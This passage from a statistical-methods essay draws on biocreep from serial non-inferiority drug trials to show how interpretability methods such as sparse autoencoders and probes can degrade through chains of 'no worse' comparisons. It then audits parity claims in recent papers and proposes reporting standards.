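The problem was worse when drug effects declined over successive trials. In these simulations, every drug worked only in some patients, and that share fell from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last. This could happen if people who respond to an existing drug stop volunteering for trials. As the share fell, the old estimate of the comparator's effect became too high, so the standard for new drugs was too low. Larger trials helped less in this case, lowering the worst figure only from 16.3% to 10.2%.

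The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to versions of existing methods that use fewer resources. In one setting, the typical new drug was weaker than the original by about a quarter of the original's effect (on a logarithmic scale), and no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. When the typical new drug was instead weaker than the latest standard by the same amount, 23.3% of series did. In both cases, the effects were also declining.

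An overestimate in the first trial also made drift more likely. Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined one setting with declining effects, where the first drug's true effect was about 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. Its average estimate was 0.66 in series that later approved an ineffective drug, and 0.55 in the others. Both averages are too high, probably because a series continued only if its first trial found a significant effect, which favours trials that overestimate the effect by chance. The ineffective drugs also tended to come late, at a median of the ninth trial, so a series can seem sound for several trials before it approves an ineffective drug.

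The low rates under constant effects depend partly on a rule that interpretability researchers may not follow. In the main simulations, a newly approved drug became the next comparator only if its estimated effect was higher than the current comparator's. But an SAE that takes less compute might become the standard for that reason, even if everyone knows it scores slightly lower.

They also depend on what counts as failure. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted only drugs with almost no effect. Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015), in *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, counted any approved drug that kept less than a set proportion of the control's effect. This definition suits pneumonia better, because an antibiotic clearly weaker than the best one can lead to more deaths even if it beats a placebo. With this definition, Odem-Davis and Fleming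 found the risk may be great even when the standard drug's effect is constant.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about whether the choice of comparator matters. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that choosing the approved drug that would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass made almost no difference. Odem-Davis and Fleming found that the choice did matter, along with the margin and any bias in the estimate of the control's effect, and they recommend always using the best available treatment. The different definitions of failure may explain the disagreement, since a weak comparator can let many mediocre drugs pass but few useless ones. People who use interpretability methods usually want to keep most of the original's quality, so the stricter definition fits their needs better.

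### What happened in real trials

Simulations show that drugs could get worse through a series of "no worse" results. The evidence on whether they actually have is mixed but mostly reassuring.

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected the margins of 174 trials, 112 of which had yes-or-no outcomes such as cure. They simulated each trial 10,000 times to estimate the probability that a treatment declared non-inferior would actually be worse than its comparator. This probability depends on how many of the new treatments being tested are worse, which they had to assume.

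| Share of new treatments that are truly worse | Average share among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

They focused on the middle row, where the median trial had a 56% probability of passing a worse treatment, and concluded that most margins give too little protection. They proposed a third limit on the margin, M3, in addition to M1 and M2. M3 would be set so that fewer than half of the treatments that pass are worse, even if 69% of those tested are worse.

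The study is good evidence that many margins are loose, but weaker evidence that treatments are deteriorating. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the 50% assumption may be more realistic than the 69% one. They also count a treatment as worse however small the difference is, so the average loss could be very small even with a 56% chance of being worse.

*Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues) estimates the average loss directly by pooling 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The combined relative risk of a bad outcome was 0.994, with a 95% interval from 0.978 to 1.010, where values below 1 favour the new treatment. Among the 130 comparisons that showed non-inferiority without superiority, the relative risk was 0.995. So the new treatments were, on average, no worse than the old ones, although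 the median margin would have allowed a 31% higher risk.

If that average applied to every step of a chain, the added risk over three steps would be at most about 3%, using the upper end of the interval (1.010³ ≈ 1.03). But the pooled trials may be too favourable, because Soonawala and colleagues could not rule out that journals had published the successful trials and left out the failures. A much smaller review, *Design, analysis and reporting of active-control randomised trials*, found an average odds ratio of 1.31 across 12 non-inferiority trials, in favour of the old treatments. That review is too small to outweigh the 170 pooled trials, but it is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

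GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) examined how the FDA had used non-inferiority trials in approving drugs and looked for evidence of biocreep. According to FDA Law Blog, GAO found none, and Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* reports that GAO credited the FDA with having minimised the potential for biocreep. This is reassuring about drug approval, where a regulator checks margins first, but interpretability has no such regulator.

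An average can also hide problems in a few fields. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, gives the examples of ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. For each, the FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics based on generations of non-inferiority trials, and these drugs may give patients no real benefit. It's hard to know how much of this is due to drift, because the first antibiotics may not have worked well either. Ear infections and sinusitis often clear up without treatment, and Fleming notes that the effects of drugs on them are small or hard to reproduce.

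Fleming also describes three generations of drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells, who are at risk of fungal infection.

1. Doctors began using the original drug in the 1970s on the evidence of trials with fewer than 100 patients, which did not reliably show a benefit.
2. A trial compared a reformulated version with the original, and both had a success rate of 49%.
3. A trial compared a newer drug, voriconazole, with the reformulated version. The success rates were 23.7% and 30.1%, and the 95% interval for the loss ran from 0.1 to 12 points.

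The reformulated drug's success rate fell from 49% to 30.1% between the two trials, largely because the trials defined a lasting fever differently. An FDA advisory committee decided in 2001 that the data did not show that voriconazole was effective enough. With a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have been tested against it. The committee did not accept so wide a margin, so the chain stopped just short of biocreep.

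Trials of medical devices carry similar risks. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found many that compared coronary stents or heart valves from different manufacturers, where the device being tested had no clear advantage to offset a loss of efficacy. The margins often allowed it more than 1.5 times the comparator's risk. The review warns of biocreep if each generation of devices is tested only against the one before.

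### Updates to medical software

Developers can update software every month, whereas drugs take years to replace. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies rules for approving such updates automatically. In its simulations, the software diagnosed a disease, and an update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 0.05 and at least one of them rose.

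In one simulation, the developer kept submitting updates that made one measure 0.025 worse and the other 0.0125 better, alternating which measure got worse. Each update looks like an acceptable trade, but after two updates both measures have fallen by 0.0125. In another simulation, the submitted models improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between getting worse for ten rounds and getting better for ten. The table shows the specificity of the model in use at the end, averaged over 50 repetitions. The results for sensitivity were almost the same.

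| Rule | Updates keep getting worse | Updates get better, then vary |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved model only | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original model only | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved model (BAC) | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| The same, with a reward for proven improvements (BABR) | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the latest model allowed a total loss of 0.068, more than the margin for a single update. Comparing with the original model prevented this, but when the models had improved first, later updates could lose much of the gain and still pass. The BAC and BABR rules avoided both problems.

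BAC (bad approval count) requires an update to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. Testing starts with the oldest model and stops at the first failure. A model that truly meets this requirement is within the margin of the best one ever approved, however long the chain. Because each test adds a chance of error, BAC also limits the expected number of bad approvals over a fixed period. BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) works similarly but allows more error after a model proves superior to the previous benchmark.

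Both rules are slower to approve good updates. When each submitted model was 0.04 better than the approved one, this slightly lowered the average specificity over the whole period, from 0.770 when updates had to match only the latest model to 0.753 with BAC and 0.757 with BABR. Neither BAC nor BABR can control errors indefinitely without becoming much slower, so Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every few years.

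The rules also assume that a model that performs better now will also perform better later. In one simulation, the patient population changed in a way that repeatedly reversed the models' ranking. BAC ended with a specificity of 0.632, while the original model would have had 0.772 at that point if it had never been updated. Comparing a new model with all the earlier ones is not enough if the comparisons soon go out of date.

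### New models, revised benchmarks and overfitted scores

Interpretability researchers often change what they test on. Suppose three papers compare B with the original method A, then C with B, then D with C. To work out D's advantage over the null baseline N from these papers, we would need

D − N = (A − N) − (A − B) − (B − C) − (C − D)

Each difference on the right comes from a separate study. The sum is correct only if each difference would have been the same in the other studies, so the constancy assumption has to hold at every link.

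A margin based on one target model can be too loose for another. This can happen even between two layers of the same model. For causal editing, an SAE with random directions could pass at layer 19 of Gemma under a margin based on layer 12. If it passed and became the comparator in the next study, almost any trained SAE would be "no worse" than the comparator at layer 12, including one that had lost most of the original's advantage. A new model could differ much more than these two layers do.

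Revising a benchmark causes the same problem as changing the definition of fever. A loss of 0.01 on SAEBench's sparse probing can't be added to a loss of 0.01 on sae-probes, because the datasets and classifiers differ. Fleming argues that changing the outcome in the antifungal trials would call for a superiority trial, because no earlier trial shows how effective the old drug is on the new outcome.

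Insensitive metrics can hide how much worse the method gets at each step. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The next trial may then compare against a worse treatment. Similarly, if a benchmark shows only a fifth of any true difference, a margin of 3 points allows a true loss of up to 15. Two steps could add up to a loss of nearly 30 points, which is more than the standard SAE's lead over a random one if that lead is 20, as it might be.

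Overfitting is harder to detect. Groups that develop methods on the same benchmark for years learn which choices raise its scores, and some of those choices don't make the explanations any better. Suppose that each successor really loses 2 points, but that its developers gain 2 points by tuning it to the benchmark:

| Method | Score on the familiar benchmark | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 79 |
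| First successor | 79 | 77 |
| Second successor | 79 | 75 |
| Third successor | 79 | 73 |

Even a direct comparison between the original method and its third successor would reveal the loss only on new tasks, not on the familiar benchmark.

There seems to be no documented case of biocreep in interpretability, where a chain of methods, each accepted as "no worse" than the last, ended up clearly worse than the original. The closest evidence is Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of older and newer SAE designs, in which probing performance trended slightly upwards. But SAE designers have mostly presented new designs as improvements, whereas the risk of biocreep is greatest for substitutes that use fewer resources. Biocreep would also be hard to notice, because few papers state a margin or rerun older methods.

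### Keeping the original in every comparison

The most direct remedy is to include the original comparator and a null baseline in every study, and to measure how much worse each new method is than the original. The table continues the invented example in which the standard SAE scores 79, a random one scores 60, and the margin is 3. Each successor is 1.5 points worse than the last, and the experiments are large enough that each interval extends 1 point either way.

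| Method | Score | Loss from the latest method | Loss from the original | Share of the original's advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | – | – | 100% |
| First successor | 77.5 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 92% |
| Second successor | 76 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 3 (2 to 4) | 84% |
| Third successor | 74.5 | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 76% |

All three successors pass when each is compared with the method just before it, but only the first passes when compared with the original. If they were tested only against the previous method, people who had agreed to give up 3 points would lose 4.5 without anyone telling them.

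If the later papers don't include the original method, readers can estimate the total loss by adding the losses from each step. If the studies are independent, the variances also add, so the interval for three steps is √3 times as wide as for one. Here the estimated total loss is 4.5 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2, which includes losses within the margin. After nine steps the interval would extend 3 points either way, so the chain could not show non-inferiority even if every estimated loss were zero. Unlike a direct comparison, this calculation also requires constancy.

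In medicine, investigators often have to rely on old data for this. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug, not only on that drug's estimated effect in an earlier comparison with another drug. Interpretability researchers can rerun the original method and the null baseline if someone has kept working code for them.

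Copying the original's old scores into each new paper saves training runs, but it repeats any error in those scores. If the original's average in the five-run example were one standard error (1.7 points) too low, every later method would appear 1.7 points closer to the original than it really was. An exaggerated first estimate had a similar effect in the drug simulations, because it also set the standard for everything that followed. Retraining the original for each new paper prevents one unlucky set of seeds from affecting the whole chain.

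The original method should not remain the only comparator once something better exists. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues where models improved first, always comparing against the original allowed later gains to be lost. A sensible compromise is to replace the comparator only when a successor proves superior, not when it proves merely non-inferior. Suppose a new SAE beats the original by 4 points, with an interval from 3 to 5. Later methods should then have to come within 3 points of this better SAE. A method that has only passed the non-inferiority test can still be useful to people with little compute.

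Even then, the original is worth keeping in the study, because the better SAE may not be better everywhere. If it no longer beats the original on a new target model, the original should be the comparator there. Comparing the original with the null baseline likewise shows whether the original still has an advantage on the new model. If running the original on the new model takes too much compute, the group can compare all the methods on a smaller model and limit its claim to that model.

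When a benchmark changes, researchers can score the original method, the current best method and the null baseline on both the old and new versions. This shows whether the original method's advantage remains and how large a margin the new version can support. Some of the tasks should be ones that nobody has used for development, since rerunning the original method on familiar tasks does not correct for overfitting.

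Sometimes a group can avoid the chain. Medical researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment might test ten days against fourteen, then seven against ten, and then five against seven. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead proposes testing many durations in one trial and fitting a curve of cure rate against duration, which avoids biocreep because the longest duration stays in the comparison. Many interpretability methods have a similar setting, such as the number of gradient steps in an attribution method or the amount of data used to train an SAE. A group could test the whole range at once and report the smallest setting that performs worse than the largest by less than the margin.

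## Judging published claims that a method is on par

Most readers can't rerun a paper's experiments, but they can check many claims of parity using the numbers it reports. The order of these seven questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What do users gain by switching? The developers should have measured the saving in compute, data or effort, including the cost of training.
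2. What did they compare the new method with? It should be the strongest method for the task, tuned as carefully as the new one.
3. How does a null baseline score? If it comes within the margin of the comparator, good scores on this benchmark cannot support a claim of parity.
4. What margin did they set, when, and why? If they set none, readers can decide how much loss they would accept before they look at the results.
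5. How large a loss does the interval still allow? If the paper prints only averages and standard deviations, readers can often calculate the interval themselves.
6. What did the developers repeat? Resampled prompts support a claim about the trained SAEs or probes in the study, while a claim about a training method needs new training runs.
7. How many versions, layers and metrics did they try before choosing the ones in the paper?

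The answers lead to one of three verdicts. A claim is *shown* if the interval rules out a loss as large as a defensible margin, on a benchmark that can detect such a loss, for the models and tasks that the claim covers. It is *not shown* if the data are consistent with a loss that large. It is *untestable on that benchmark* if a useless method would score about as well as the existing method.

A claim judged "not shown" may still be true. The five-run SAE experiment at the start gets this verdict, although its two methods could be equally good.

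### Six claims from recent papers

Four papers provide examples. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced an SAE that transforms the activations before encoding them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) trained probes to detect when a language model is about to make an error. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built an SAE that also learns how concepts follow one another in a text. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) changed SAE training so that linear probes' predictions on the SAE's output would be closer to their predictions on the original activations.

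| Source | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues | The new design has "the same computational cost as a TopK SAE of the same width" | Shown for using a trained SAE, not for training one |
| Carmichael | A small neural network is "statistically equivalent to the linear probe across 10 models" | Shown for an untuned network only |
| Carmichael | On new tasks, the probe catches errors at a rate "near the language-modeling ceiling" | Untestable on that benchmark |
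| Song and colleagues | The new SAE and two others have "statistical equivalence" in reconstruction loss | Not shown |
| Song and colleagues | The new SAE is "on par with established SAEs on SAEBench tasks" | Not shown |
| Deshpande | The new SAEs "pass natural-text output-KL noninferiority" | Shown |

### Checking a claim of equal cost

*Shaped SAEs* introduces MF-SAE, which passes the activations through a learned linear map, matches the result against its directions, and maps the reconstruction back. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues argue that MF-SAE takes the same amount of compute as a TopK SAE because it scores all the directions with one matrix multiplication and decodes with another.

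But this leaves out the two maps. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and the smaller MF-SAE has 16,384 directions. Scoring and decoding take 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 multiplications per token, or about 75 million. The two maps add 2 × 2,304², or about 11 million (14%). With 32,768 directions, they add 7%. After training, users can multiply the maps into the directions once, and the two designs then require the same compute to run.

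The paper mostly claims that MF-SAEs are better than existing SAEs, not on par with them, but its comparisons would also suit a claim of parity. It compares MF-SAEs with TopK SAEs saved at two stages of training. The first was trained on about 30 million tokens, close to the 28.7 million used for the MF-SAEs, so this comparison tests the design. The second was trained on 300 million, which tests whether someone who already has a fully trained TopK SAE should switch. An MF-SAE that was no worse than the second would also have reached that level with about a tenth of the training data.

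### Linear probes and small neural networks

Carmichael's probes read a model's activations and predict which tokens the model will get badly wrong. Much of this can already be predicted from the model's own confidence, so a probe's score is its correlation with the model's error after controlling for the model's confidence and the size of the activations. Linear probes scored between 0.19 and 0.38 on most models but only about 0.1 on five. To find out whether the low scores came from the models or from using such simple probes, Carmichael compared linear probes with a two-layer neural network (an MLP).

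The test was well designed in several ways. For each of ten models, Carmichael averaged the difference between the two kinds of probe over several seeds, then ran TOST on the ten averages with a margin of 0.03. This makes the model the unit of replication, which suits a claim "across 10 models". Carmichael also included probes trained on shuffled labels as null baselines. On GPT-2, these scored 0.014 on average and the real probe scored 0.292, so the margin is about a tenth of the real probe's lead. On Pythia-1.4B, where the real probe scored 0.106, the margin is more than a quarter of the lead.

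The margin's justification is weaker. Carmichael set it at 0.03, twice 0.015, because scores among each model's three best layers differed by less than 0.015. That difference shows how much the choice among those layers affects the score, which doesn't establish how much accuracy a user could give up. The description of the test also omits the average difference and its interval, so readers cannot check the claim against a stricter margin.

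The main difficulty is that the comparator, an MLP, used the same training settings as the linear probe, and those may not suit an MLP. In a separate experiment, Carmichael tried 12 combinations of settings for the MLP, chose the best on validation data and scored it on test data. The tuned MLP beat the linear probe on all ten models, by 0.014 to 0.067.

| Model | Linear probe | Tuned MLP |
|---|---|---|
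| GPT-2 | 0.293 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.295 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.228 | 0.296 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.126 | 0.139 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 |

The tuned MLP has an average advantage of 0.038, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.050, if we treat the ten models as independent. For Llama 3.2 3B, which was tested at two layers, this average uses the layer from the main analysis. The interval is probably too narrow because five of the models are from the Qwen family. The linear probe seems to have kept its standard settings, and tuning it too might have narrowed the gap. Still, these results do not support a claim that a linear probe is within 0.03 of a good MLP.

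Carmichael's wider argument does not depend on that claim. On the models where linear probes did badly, the tuned MLP reached at most 0.172, below the 0.21 that Carmichael treats as the lower limit for a healthy model. This is good evidence that the linear probe's simplicity was not the main reason for the low scores.

### A monitor that flags at random

Carmichael also counted the errors that a probe catches and a monitor of the model's confidence misses when each flags the 20% of cases it scores as most suspicious. On ordinary text, these made up 12–15% of all errors. On question-answering tasks, with no further training of the probes, they made up 10.9–13.4% in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The probes thus seem to work almost as well on new tasks as on familiar text.

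But a monitor that flags a random fifth of everything would do almost as well, because it would flag a fifth of the errors that the confidence monitor missed. On GPT-2, Carmichael calculated that those make up 13.0% of all errors, compared with 14.9% for the probe. The probe's lead over the random monitor is therefore 1.9 points, and any margin for this measure would have to be smaller. Even on Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe's correlation with error was only 0.091, the probe caught 11.6%.

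Carmichael did not calculate the random rate for the question-answering tasks and acknowledges that the results there do not show an advantage over random flagging. We can work out the possible range for one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of a set of medical questions wrong:

- If its confidence were useless, the confidence monitor would flag 20% of the wrong answers. A random monitor would then catch a fifth of the other 80%, or 16%.
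- If its confidence were as informative as possible, every flag would fall on a wrong answer, and the confidence monitor would catch half of them. A random monitor would catch a fifth of the other half, or 10%.

The real probe caught 13.4%, within the range that random flagging could reach. The probe may still be useful on these tasks, but this measure cannot show that it is. Carmichael could test the claim by calculating the random rate for each task and comparing how far the probe exceeds it on old and new tasks.

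### A margin of 0.001 on reconstruction loss

As a separate gain, Song and colleagues' SAE learns which concepts tend to follow others, such as "affirmed" after "appeals" in legal text. They measured this by dividing the learned strength of a known relation by the standard deviation of all the strengths. On legal text, their SAE scored 19.95, and a regression fitted to an ordinary SAE's latents scored 0.54. Some of that gap may come from their training penalty, which pushes most strengths towards zero and so reduces the standard deviation.

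They expected the new SAE to be only "on par" on the usual metrics. They compared it with TopK and an older design, ReLU. Absorption measures how often a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken its place.

| SAE | Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | Probing, one latent | Absorption (lower is better) | Autointerp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.0110 | 0.6555 | 0.0141 | 0.6791 |
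| TopK | 0.0097 | 0.7141 | 0.0280 | 0.6822 |
| Song and colleagues' | 0.0108 | 0.6736 | 0.0139 | 0.6883 |

For reconstruction loss, Song and colleagues ran TOST on each pair of methods, with 100 samples per method and a margin of 0.001. They report that all the 90% intervals lay within the margin. This is more than most papers do, but the result conflicts with their table, where the new SAE's loss differs from TopK's by 0.0011 and the ReLU SAE's differs from TopK's by 0.0013. An interval for a difference in means always includes the estimate, so an interval around 0.0013 cannot lie within ±0.001. Rounding could explain the first gap but not the second, which must be at least 0.0012. The test samples' averages must therefore differ from the values in the table, and the paper does not explain why.

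The test could also show equivalence only if the estimated difference was very small. Song and colleagues calculated that they had 80% power to detect a shift of 0.00127. With 100 samples per method, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.003, so each 90% interval would extend about 0.0007 on either side of its estimate. It would fit within the margin only if the estimated difference was below about 0.0003. In the table, only the new SAE and the ReLU SAE differ by so little.

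It is also unclear what counts as a sample. The paper lists three random seeds, so the samples were probably not 100 separately trained SAEs per method. If they were batches of text, the test covers only the particular SAEs that processed them.

Song and colleagues also don't explain why a difference of 0.001 would be harmless. It is only about a tenth of the TopK SAE's loss, but it is three-quarters of the gap in loss between the ReLU and TopK designs, which differ by almost 0.06 on probing. When they later compared a larger version of their SAE with a smaller one, they described performance as "at a similar level", although the losses were 0.0059 and 0.0108, a difference almost five times their margin.

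The broader claim, that the new SAE is on par on SAEBench, has no margin or test. The new SAE scored better than both the ReLU and TopK SAEs on absorption, and its lead on autointerp is smaller than the noise Chanin measured. On probing, it beat the ReLU SAE but scored 0.04 below TopK, a loss of about 19% of TopK's advantage over guessing. This loss is slightly larger than the smallest difference Chanin found reliable on this metric. That threshold comes from a different SAE on a different model, but it suggests that the loss is real for these two SAEs. TopK is also the closer comparator, because the new SAE uses TopK selection.

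### Matched pairs and resampled text

Deshpande improved one measure and then tested whether the change had harmed others. Disagreement between linear probes fitted to the output of the new SAE, called DPSAE, and probes fitted to the original activations was 10.6–11.4% lower than with a standard SAE. Each training step took 21% longer.

Each DPSAE was matched with a standard SAE that had the same starting weights, training text, text order and number of latents. Their reconstruction errors differed by at most 0.31%, and each activated about 31 latents per token. Without this matching, a better score could have come from better reconstruction or more active latents. When Deshpande tried to compare DPSAE with another training objective, none of five settings reached the required reconstruction error, so the paper leaves that comparison unresolved.

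Deshpande also limited the effect of trying several versions. Deshpande chose the strength of the new training objective from seven values by a rule fixed beforehand, using shorter training runs and separate data, then trained three new pairs of SAEs with the chosen value.

To test for harm, Deshpande inserted each SAE's output into GPT-2 in place of the original activations and measured how much the model's predictions changed (the KL divergence). Before opening the 2,048 test passages, Deshpande set the margin at a ratio of 1.01, which allows DPSAE to change the predictions at most 1% more than its partner does.

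| Training pair | Change in predictions, DPSAE / standard (95% interval) | Loss of accuracy in naming the recipient, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9905 (0.9880 to 0.9929) | 2.39 (1.61 to 3.22) |
| 2 | 0.9744 (0.9720 to 0.9768) | 0.88 (0.20 to 1.56) |
| 3 | 0.9777 (0.9755 to 0.9800) | 1.51 (0.88 to 2.20) |

Deshpande calculated these intervals by resampling the passages or prompts, using the same ones for both SAEs in a pair. The intervals therefore cover variation in text but not in training. This matters because the ratios for the first two pairs differ by much more than either interval would suggest.

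For a claim about the training method, we can treat the three ratios as three observations. Their mean is 0.981, with a t interval from 0.960 to 1.002. If the ratios are roughly normal, the claim of non-inferiority holds for this layer of GPT-2 small, because the interval's upper end is below 1.01. But the interval includes 1, so the three pairs do not show that the new method is better on this measure, even though each pair's own interval lies below 1.

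The last column of the table shows why the claim has to be limited to ordinary text. On 2,048 prompts that asked which person in a sentence receives an object, each DPSAE did worse than its partner, by 1.6 points on average. These three DPSAEs clearly lost accuracy, but another three might not, because the interval with pairs as the observations runs from −0.3 to 3.5 points. Someone studying this task would need to set a margin for it, and with a margin of 3 points, the claim would be "not shown".

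### An audit of claims about compressed models

Developers often compress language models by storing their weights with fewer bits, then report that quality is unchanged. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checked whether the reported evaluations could support these claims.

Singh fixed the rules and the list of claims before calculating any verdicts. The audit covered research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. A source qualified if its text or a table caption described a compressed model as equal to or negligibly different from the original on a benchmark. Two separate language-model sessions extracted the details, and Singh resolved their disagreements. One of the 17 claims turned out not to qualify because its supposed quotation was not in the source.

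The audit then compared the number of benchmark questions in each evaluation with the number needed for TOST. Suppose the original and compressed models differ in whether they answer correctly on a fraction q of the questions. If gains and losses balance, the variance of the difference on one question is q, and the number needed is

n = q(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / M²

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, exactly one of the two models being compared was right on typically 14% of the questions. None of the sources reported this share, so Singh estimated it from 1,707 comparisons in public records. At that rate, a comparison needs about 2,164 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that an equally accurate model is less than 2 points worse, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing one that is 2 points worse.

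This formula understates the number of questions needed for 80% power. It gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but when the models are truly equal, the chance that both pass is about 60%. Reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions.

| Result | Sources, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Stated a margin in advance | 0 |
| Released answers to individual questions for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
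| Reported too little, or used a measure that did not fit the calculation | 5 |
| Used enough questions for a margin of 2 points | 10 |
| Used too few questions | 1 |

Most evaluations that Singh could assess were therefore large enough. The ten that were also had enough questions for a margin of 1 point, which requires four times as many as a margin of 2 points, so correcting the formula would not change their result at 2 points. The exception had 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010, but it would have been large enough with a slightly lower q. Singh does not call any of the claims false.

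The margin mattered more than the other choices. At one stage, Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which made four or five evaluations look too small. Singh withdrew that analysis because a measured result does not establish how much loss is acceptable.

A large enough comparison can still give an unclear result. Of the 1,707 comparisons in public records, 1,207 showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a significant difference. Eleven showed both, as in pattern 6 at the start.

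Singh also compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the weights. Drawing a different sample from the same source reversed which method scored higher in five of the eight combinations. In one of these five, the average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the questions one method's model was right and the other's was wrong. A paper that used one sample could have reported either method as slightly better, and the average scores would not have shown most of these disagreements.

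### What an audit of interpretability would need

It is unclear whether anyone has audited interpretability papers in this way. Chanin's audit of SAEBench tested the metrics, not the claims that papers base on them.

Such an audit could use Singh's fixed list of sources and phrases, with additions such as "comparable" and "matches". It would also need a rule for whether a table without comment counts as a claim. Singh looked at six model descriptions from one publisher, all with the same kind of evidence. Three stated the claim in a sentence, two showed it as two scores side by side, and one had it only in a table cell. A second human reader would also help, since Singh worked alone.

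The auditors could not use the same margin for every metric, because a trained SAE's lead over a null baseline varies too much between metrics and layers. They would need null baselines for each benchmark, model and layer to distinguish claims that have not been shown from claims that cannot be tested.

Auditors would also need the variation between training runs, which is harder to get than answers to individual questions. If the spread over three seeds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is typical, a one-latent probing experiment with three training runs per method has 80% power only for margins of at least 0.06. That is about twice the trained SAE's lead over the frozen decoder at layer 12 of Gemma. A public collection of SAEs trained with many seeds would let auditors estimate this variation without retraining every method.

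## What a report should contain

Missing details made several of the claims above hard to judge. Carmichael left out the average difference behind the equivalence test, and Song and colleagues did not explain what counted as a sample. Medical journals have long had the same problem with trial reports. Their main remedy is CONSORT, a checklist of what every report of a randomised trial should include.

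### CONSORT and how well investigators follow it

CONSORT dates from 1996, and its latest version is the *CONSORT 2025 statement*. Non-inferiority and equivalence trials have had their own extension since *Reporting of noninferiority and equivalence randomized trials* (2006). Piaggio and colleagues revised it in 2012 to fit the 2010 version of CONSORT, according to EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013). Another revision began in 2025, but EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* still lists it as unfinished. Until it is finished, investigators have to combine the 2025 checklist with an extension written for the 2010 version.

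The 2012 extension asks them to:

- identify the trial as a non-inferiority trial in the title and explain why they chose that design
- state the margin and the reason for it
- say whether the patients, comparator and outcomes resemble those in the trials that showed the comparator works
- say whether they used the margin to calculate the sample size
- say whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided, and preferably show it in a figure with the margin
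- justify any switch from a non-inferiority claim to a superiority claim.

The systematic review *Non-Inferiority Trials* found that nearly all reports stated a margin but only half justified its size, up from 30–45% in earlier reviews. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (2024) found that investigators set margins without statistical considerations. Nobody has then checked the margin against M1, so even a successful trial can't confirm that the new treatment would beat a placebo. Reports also leave out more basic information. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* (Schiller, Burchardi and colleagues, 2012) checked 209 reports and found that half did not describe the method of randomisation.

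Fewer than a quarter of the studies in *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* had a figure showing both the interval and the margin. Such a figure would have exposed an error that the review describes in a 2021 trial, which concluded that bisoprolol, a heart drug, was non-inferior to placebo. The margin was a drop of 1.38, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.67 to 2.49, so it included larger drops. The reported estimate was −0.41, but the midpoint of the interval is +0.41, which suggests a misprint in the sign of the estimate or the signs of the interval. The interval would extend past the margin in either case.

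### A standard for interpretability papers

These nine items are for papers that claim a method is no worse than an existing one. Each prevents a particular error.

| Item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gain | What users save by switching, including the cost of training | Replacing a method for no benefit |
| 2. Comparator | Why it is the strongest method for the task, and how much tuning each method received | Matching a method that is weak or badly tuned |
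| 3. Controls | Scores of a null baseline and a degraded comparator | Relying on a benchmark that cannot detect a loss |
| 4. Margin | The largest acceptable loss, the reason for it and the date the group set it | Choosing a margin to fit the result |
| 5. Interval | The 95% interval for the difference between the methods | Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" |
| 6. Runs | What the group repeated, how many times, and which runs it dropped | Counting prompts as if they were training runs |
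| 7. Search | Every metric, layer and variant the group tried | Publishing only the lucky results |
| 8. Original | The difference from a fixed original method | Letting small losses add up over several papers |
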